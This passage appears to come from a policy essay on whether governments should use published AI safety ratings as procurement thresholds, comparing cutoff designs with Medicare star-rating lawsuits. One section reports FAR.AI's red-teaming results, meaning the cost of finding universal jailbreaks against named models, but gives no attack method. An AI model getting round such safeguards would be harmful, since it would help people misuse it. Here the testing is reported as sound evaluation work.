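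### Laws built around companies' own documents

The European Union and several American states regulate the most advanced models directly. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria if their models pose what the EU calls systemic risk. The code also requires them to test these models with methods at least as good as the state of the art. Acceptable methods include benchmarks, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and trials with human users, but the passages that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) quotes in its grading sheets don't set a minimum score.

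The American state laws take a similar approach. Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, a large developer that releases a new advanced model must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could therefore comply by reporting a bad result or no outside involvement. SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits, but auditors check whether a company meets its obligations, whereas raters compare it with a scale they chose.

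It is harder to tell whether any insurer or investor uses a rating, because they rarely publish how they set their prices. Stelling and colleagues list investors among the possible users of their assessments but don't name one that has used them. An insurer that covers businesses against damage caused by an AI model would also have a reason to look at the model's test results.

### How ratings have reached lawmakers

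Raters have influenced law more through the questions they ask companies than through the scores they give. Wan and colleagues say that policymakers incorporated the 2023 edition of Stanford's transparency index into the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models and into a US bill, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. This is the raters' own account, and lawmakers were already discussing transparency, so they might have written similar rules anyway. But the claim is plausible, because a list of 100 specific things a company could disclose is a useful starting point for drafting a law.

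This kind of influence doesn't create a cliff effect. If a law requires developers to describe their training data, the duty applies to all of them, whatever their scores. A company can't escape it by earning points elsewhere in the index, and it gains no legal advantage if its total rises from 49 to 50.

Officials could also use FLI's notes, which match its indicators to legal provisions. For example, FLI found no mention of tests for biological or cyber risks in its evidence on Mistral Large 3, a model from a French company, and its notes list the part of the EU code that covers such tests. An EU official could reasonably ask Mistral about this. Before finding a violation, the official would need to check whether the duty applied to that model and whether Mistral had run tests without publishing them. A low grade can therefore suggest where to investigate, but it doesn't prove a violation.

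Stelling and colleagues note that SaferAI's criteria resemble parts of the EU code, and suggest that an adapted version could help check compliance. The published quotations and reasons would be more useful than the total score, since an official needs to know which commitment is missing.

FAR.AI has made the most direct proposal for using a rating in purchasing. Alongside its security ranking, it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that an advanced model should withstand. Every defence needed to meet the standard is already used by at least one developer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard for public-sector purchases.

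The word "standard" can make such a proposal sound more settled than it is. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) points out that a technical standard normally has the agreement of experts and the approval of a recognised body. AI evaluations often have neither, yet policymakers and companies talk about them as if they did. Abdu and Jacobs argue that this moves decisions about acceptable risk away from regulators and specialists in fields such as consumer protection, and towards the people who design the tests, some of whom work for the companies whose products are tested.

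The same concern applies to independent raters. If a government bought only from developers with a C+ in FLI's index, FLI's seven reviewers would in effect decide who could sell to it. The reviewers are well qualified to judge AI safety, but FLI asked them for their honest opinions, not to decide which companies should be eligible for public contracts.

### OpenAI under a C+ rule

A C+ is worth 2.3 on FLI's scale. The table shows the scores of the three leading companies in the last three editions.

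| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |
| December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

If the government had required at least a C+, OpenAI would have been ineligible in July 2025, eligible in December and ineligible again the following July, after its score fell by only 0.03. If the government had required a B-, which is worth 2.7, no company would have qualified in any of the three editions. Anthropic would have missed by 0.06, then 0.03, then 0.04.

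A few small changes in grades would be enough to reverse these results. FLI doesn't say how many of its seven reviewers graded each domain, but if five did, each company received 30 grades across the six domains. Raising one of those grades by a single step, such as from C to C+, would raise the domain average by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01. OpenAI needed another 0.02, so two such changes would probably have made it eligible, though it might have needed a third because the published score is rounded. Anthropic would have needed about four to reach a B-.

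Two grades out of 30 could easily differ because a reviewer was tired or had recently read a critical news story, or because OpenAI's practices really had become slightly worse. A C+ rule would treat these cases the same, because the score doesn't show which one occurred.

The result also depends on how FLI converts numbers into letters. Its tables give OpenAI's score of 2.28 a C, which is consistent with rounding down, but the text of the same report calls it a C+. FLI's web page for the index gives values only for whole letters, so it doesn't settle which grade is right. If FLI had rounded every score to the nearest grade, six of the nine companies would have moved up a step, including OpenAI to C+ and Anthropic to B-. The inconsistency does little harm in a report for general readers, but OpenAI could dispute its grade if a government contract depended on it.

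As the threshold model predicts, the rule would also give OpenAI a strong incentive to gain another 0.02 points in the easiest way available, but it might give xAI, which would need another 1.65 points, no incentive at all.

### A different rater would choose different suppliers

A government that wanted to use a rating would have to choose one, and the raters disagree. The next table compares five developers. Stelling et al. and Wan et al. assessed the companies before February 2026, and the other two columns date from July 2026.

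| Developer | FLI | SaferAI | Stanford's transparency index | FAR.AI's cost of a reliable attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 46 | None found below about $14,000 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | 35 | None found below about $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% | 41 | Under $300 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 31 | Not tested |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% | 14 | $58 |

All four ratings put Anthropic first or joint first among these companies, and xAI last. They agree less about the companies in between. With a pass mark of 21% on SaferAI's scale, Meta would pass and Google DeepMind would fail. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, so any pass mark from 6% to 20% on its scale would reverse that result.

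SaferAI's ranking depends on its choice to weight its four categories equally. Meta scored 23% for identifying risks, 27% for analysing them, 20% for treating them and 15% for governance, while Google DeepMind scored 22%, 21%, 27% and 12%. If SaferAI counted risk treatment twice, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta by 21.8% to 21.0%. A buyer could reasonably prefer that weighting because treatment is the step that prevents harm, but equal weights are just as easy to defend.

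Stelling and colleagues argue that the ratings complement one another because each measures a different part of safety practice. A reader with time to compare several ratings can learn from their differences, but a purchasing rule that names only one does not use that information.

FLI and FAR.AI disagree in a way that matters more to buyers. FLI gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same letter grade. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. It found one for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. It found none for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

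FLI's grade could still be right despite that difference of at least 46 times, because it is an average that includes whistleblowing, company structure and lobbying, while FAR.AI tested one product against one kind of misuse with its own tools. A public agency that wants to offer a chatbot to millions of people would learn more from FAR.AI, while one that needs to know whether its supplier would admit to a serious accident would learn more from FLI's evidence on governance. Anyone writing a rule should therefore start with the risk the buyer is worried about, and then look for a rating that measures it.

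### Medicare's star ratings and single phone calls

The US government already ties large payments to a rating of private companies. Medicare, its health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, lets members join a private plan at public expense. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, rates the quality of these Medicare Advantage plans from one to five stars, in half-star steps. Plans with at least four stars earn a bonus. If the bonus were worth $30 a month for each member, a plan with 100,000 members would lose $36 million a year by falling from four stars to three and a half. It might also lose customers, who can see the stars when they choose a plan.

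The stars combine many measures, including one for telephone service. Testers posing as customers ring a plan's call centre to check, among other things, whether it can provide help in a foreign language. These calls directly test what a company does, and AI ratings based on documents have no such test. But each plan receives a limited number of calls. If a plan gets 20 calls and must pass 95% of them, a second failure puts it below the threshold.

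In September 2024, UnitedHealthcare sued CMS over one of these calls. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Grants UnitedHealth Group's Request for New 'Star Rating'* reports that the tester spoke French and reached a French-speaking agent. CMS still recorded the call as unsuccessful, saying the caller had not connected with the call centre. UnitedHealthcare said this one result had unfairly lowered the ratings of several of its plans.

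The judge agreed that CMS had acted "contrary to its own guidelines" (Becker's Payer Issues, *UnitedHealthcare beats CMS in Medicare Advantage star ratings lawsuit*). On 22 November he ordered CMS to recalculate the ratings without the call and publish them immediately (Fierce Healthcare, *UnitedHealthcare wins 2025 star ratings lawsuit requiring CMS to recalculate results*). He rejected a separate complaint that CMS had held UnitedHealthcare to a different standard from its competitor Elevance. Healthcare Dive estimated that the decision could increase UnitedHealthcare's earnings by millions of dollars.

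CMS appealed the UnitedHealth ruling, then dropped the appeal. By then other insurers had also sued CMS, as Healthcare Finance News' *CMS withdraws appeal of UnitedHealth's star ratings lawsuit* describes. Centene said that CMS had penalised it for a call that never reached its call centre. In June 2024 Elevance had won a case about how CMS calculated its ratings, and it sued again that November.

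In July 2025, Humana filed a complaint about test calls and the cut-offs that determine how many stars a plan gets. Humana (2025) pointed out that the share of members in plans with three and a half stars, just short of the bonus, had risen from 15.89% to 27.71% in one year, and said there was no broader sign that plans had become worse. Humana had money at stake, and quality could have fallen in ways that its figures didn't capture. But if the cut-offs moved while quality stayed the same, many plans would have lost their bonuses without doing anything differently.

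These lawsuits show that companies will dispute even the smallest piece of evidence when enough money depends on it, but not that the stars are a poor guide to quality in general. Some of the disputes are worthwhile, since UnitedHealthcare turned out to be right about its call, but an insurer can also spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on interpreters.

A developer that narrowly missed a C+ would find it harder to challenge its grade in court than UnitedHealthcare did. The insurer won because the judge could compare CMS's written guidelines with what happened on one call. FLI sets no fixed weights and keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so a developer such as OpenAI could not find out which judgement had lost it a contract. A court might consider that unfair. If the government made FLI publish each reviewer's grades, companies could challenge them, but reviewers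 might then hesitate to give a harsh grade to a company that could sue.

### Ways to use a rating without a cliff

A buyer can use a sliding scale so that small differences in scores have small effects on the outcome. Suppose an agency compares bids for a $100 million contract and treats each full point on FLI's scale as worth 5% of the price. The 0.02 points that separate OpenAI from a C+ would then be worth $100,000. If the agency instead required a C+, OpenAI could lose the whole contract.

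This arrangement rewards improvement at every level, so even a company with an F has a reason to do better. It also puts a price on safety, which some buyers wouldn't accept. Anthropic's lead over xAI would be worth about $10 million, so xAI could overcome it by bidding $11 million less. The agency could prevent this by adding a low minimum score, though that would bring back a cliff at a lower level. A sliding scale also gives companies a reason to inflate their scores at every point, as the finer scale for American insurers' bonds does.

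A margin of error would account for chance more directly. Suppose reviewers' grades for a company typically vary by 0.7 points around the average for each domain, and the errors are independent. With 30 grades, the overall score would have a margin of about 0.25 either way, so OpenAI's 2.28 would be indistinguishable from 2.3. The real margin is probably wider, because a strict reviewer tends to be strict in every domain. FLI could calculate the margin from the individual grades without publishing them.

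The agency might then exclude only companies clearly below 2.3, meaning those with scores under 2.05. OpenAI would qualify easily, but Google DeepMind, at 2.01, would miss by 0.04, so a small difference in score could still exclude a company. The advantage is that any company below the new line would be much more likely to deserve exclusion under the original standard.

The agency could also require a higher score to join its list of suppliers than to stay on it. If a company needed 2.3 to join and lost its place only below 2.2, OpenAI would have qualified in December 2025 and kept its place the following July, when it scored 2.28. This would spare buyers the cost of switching suppliers over a change of 0.03, but it would be unfair to a newcomer that also scored 2.28 and had to stay out.

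Using several ratings would make the result depend less on any one rater's choices. An agency could require a pass from two out of three, for example. But the AI raters are not independent. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and some of AI Lab Watch's research, so an error by either could also affect FLI's grades. The raters' scales also mean different things. Averaging SaferAI's 21% for Meta with AI Lab Watch's 5% gives 13%, but nobody could tell from that figure what Meta does or doesn't do. It would be clearer to set a separate requirement for each area of safety, such as resistance to misuse and accident reporting, and use the rating that measures it best.

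Appeals can correct factual mistakes, such as a rater overlooking a policy that a company had published. They are less suited to matters of opinion, because a judge has no better way than a reviewer to decide whether a company's research deserves a C or a C+. They also take time. UnitedHealthcare got its decision in less than two months, which is quick for a lawsuit but about a third of the time an FLI grade stays current. Giving a company notice and time to correct a problem could be faster. GSA's June draft includes such a step before the government can end a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring. However, the quickest way for a company to correct a low safety grade might be to write a new document rather than adopt a safer practice.

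Finally, a buyer can make its own assessment, as the White House memo requires. It can examine the particular model it wants, including any changes a reseller has made, which a rating of the developer would not cover. It can also consider how it plans to use the model, since a tool that summarises public reports needs fewer safeguards than one that gives medical advice.

Many buyers, however, lack the staff to do this well. Vought acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller may get little information unless the developer cooperates. The US government could share the work, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models. FLI's evidence shows that the center examined GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks. A local council or school can't get such help as easily, and might have to trust either the seller or a published rating.

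### When a simple threshold makes sense

Despite these problems, a simple threshold has advantages. A small organisation can apply it quickly. Suppliers know in advance what they have to achieve, and a rival or a journalist can check whether the buyer followed the rule. An official who assesses each bidder separately can more easily favour a well-connected company. Crossing the threshold also brings a large reward, which could persuade a developer to make an expensive change when a small discount would not.

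The harm from a hard cutoff depends largely on how many companies score close to it. FAR.AI's results show a wide gap between two models that failed against attacks costing under $300 and two that withstood every attack costing less than about $14,000. A buyer that set the cutoff at $1,000 would therefore accept the same models as one that set it at $10,000. FAR.AI also presents its standard as a floor that every developer could reach with known methods. It is easier to justify excluding a company for lacking defences its competitors already have than for scoring 2.28 instead of 2.30.

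FLI's July scores also contain a gap, between Meta's 1.32 and Google DeepMind's 2.01. If a government required a C-, which is worth 1.7, Google DeepMind would become ineligible only if almost all of its 30 grades fell by a step. But such gaps don't last. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had scored 1.76 and would have passed by only 0.06. An official who set the minimum after seeing the scores would also know which companies it would exclude, and could be suspected of targeting them. A buyer could avoid that suspicion by deciding what level of safety it needs before the next scores come out, but it would then risk a supplier landing just below the minimum.
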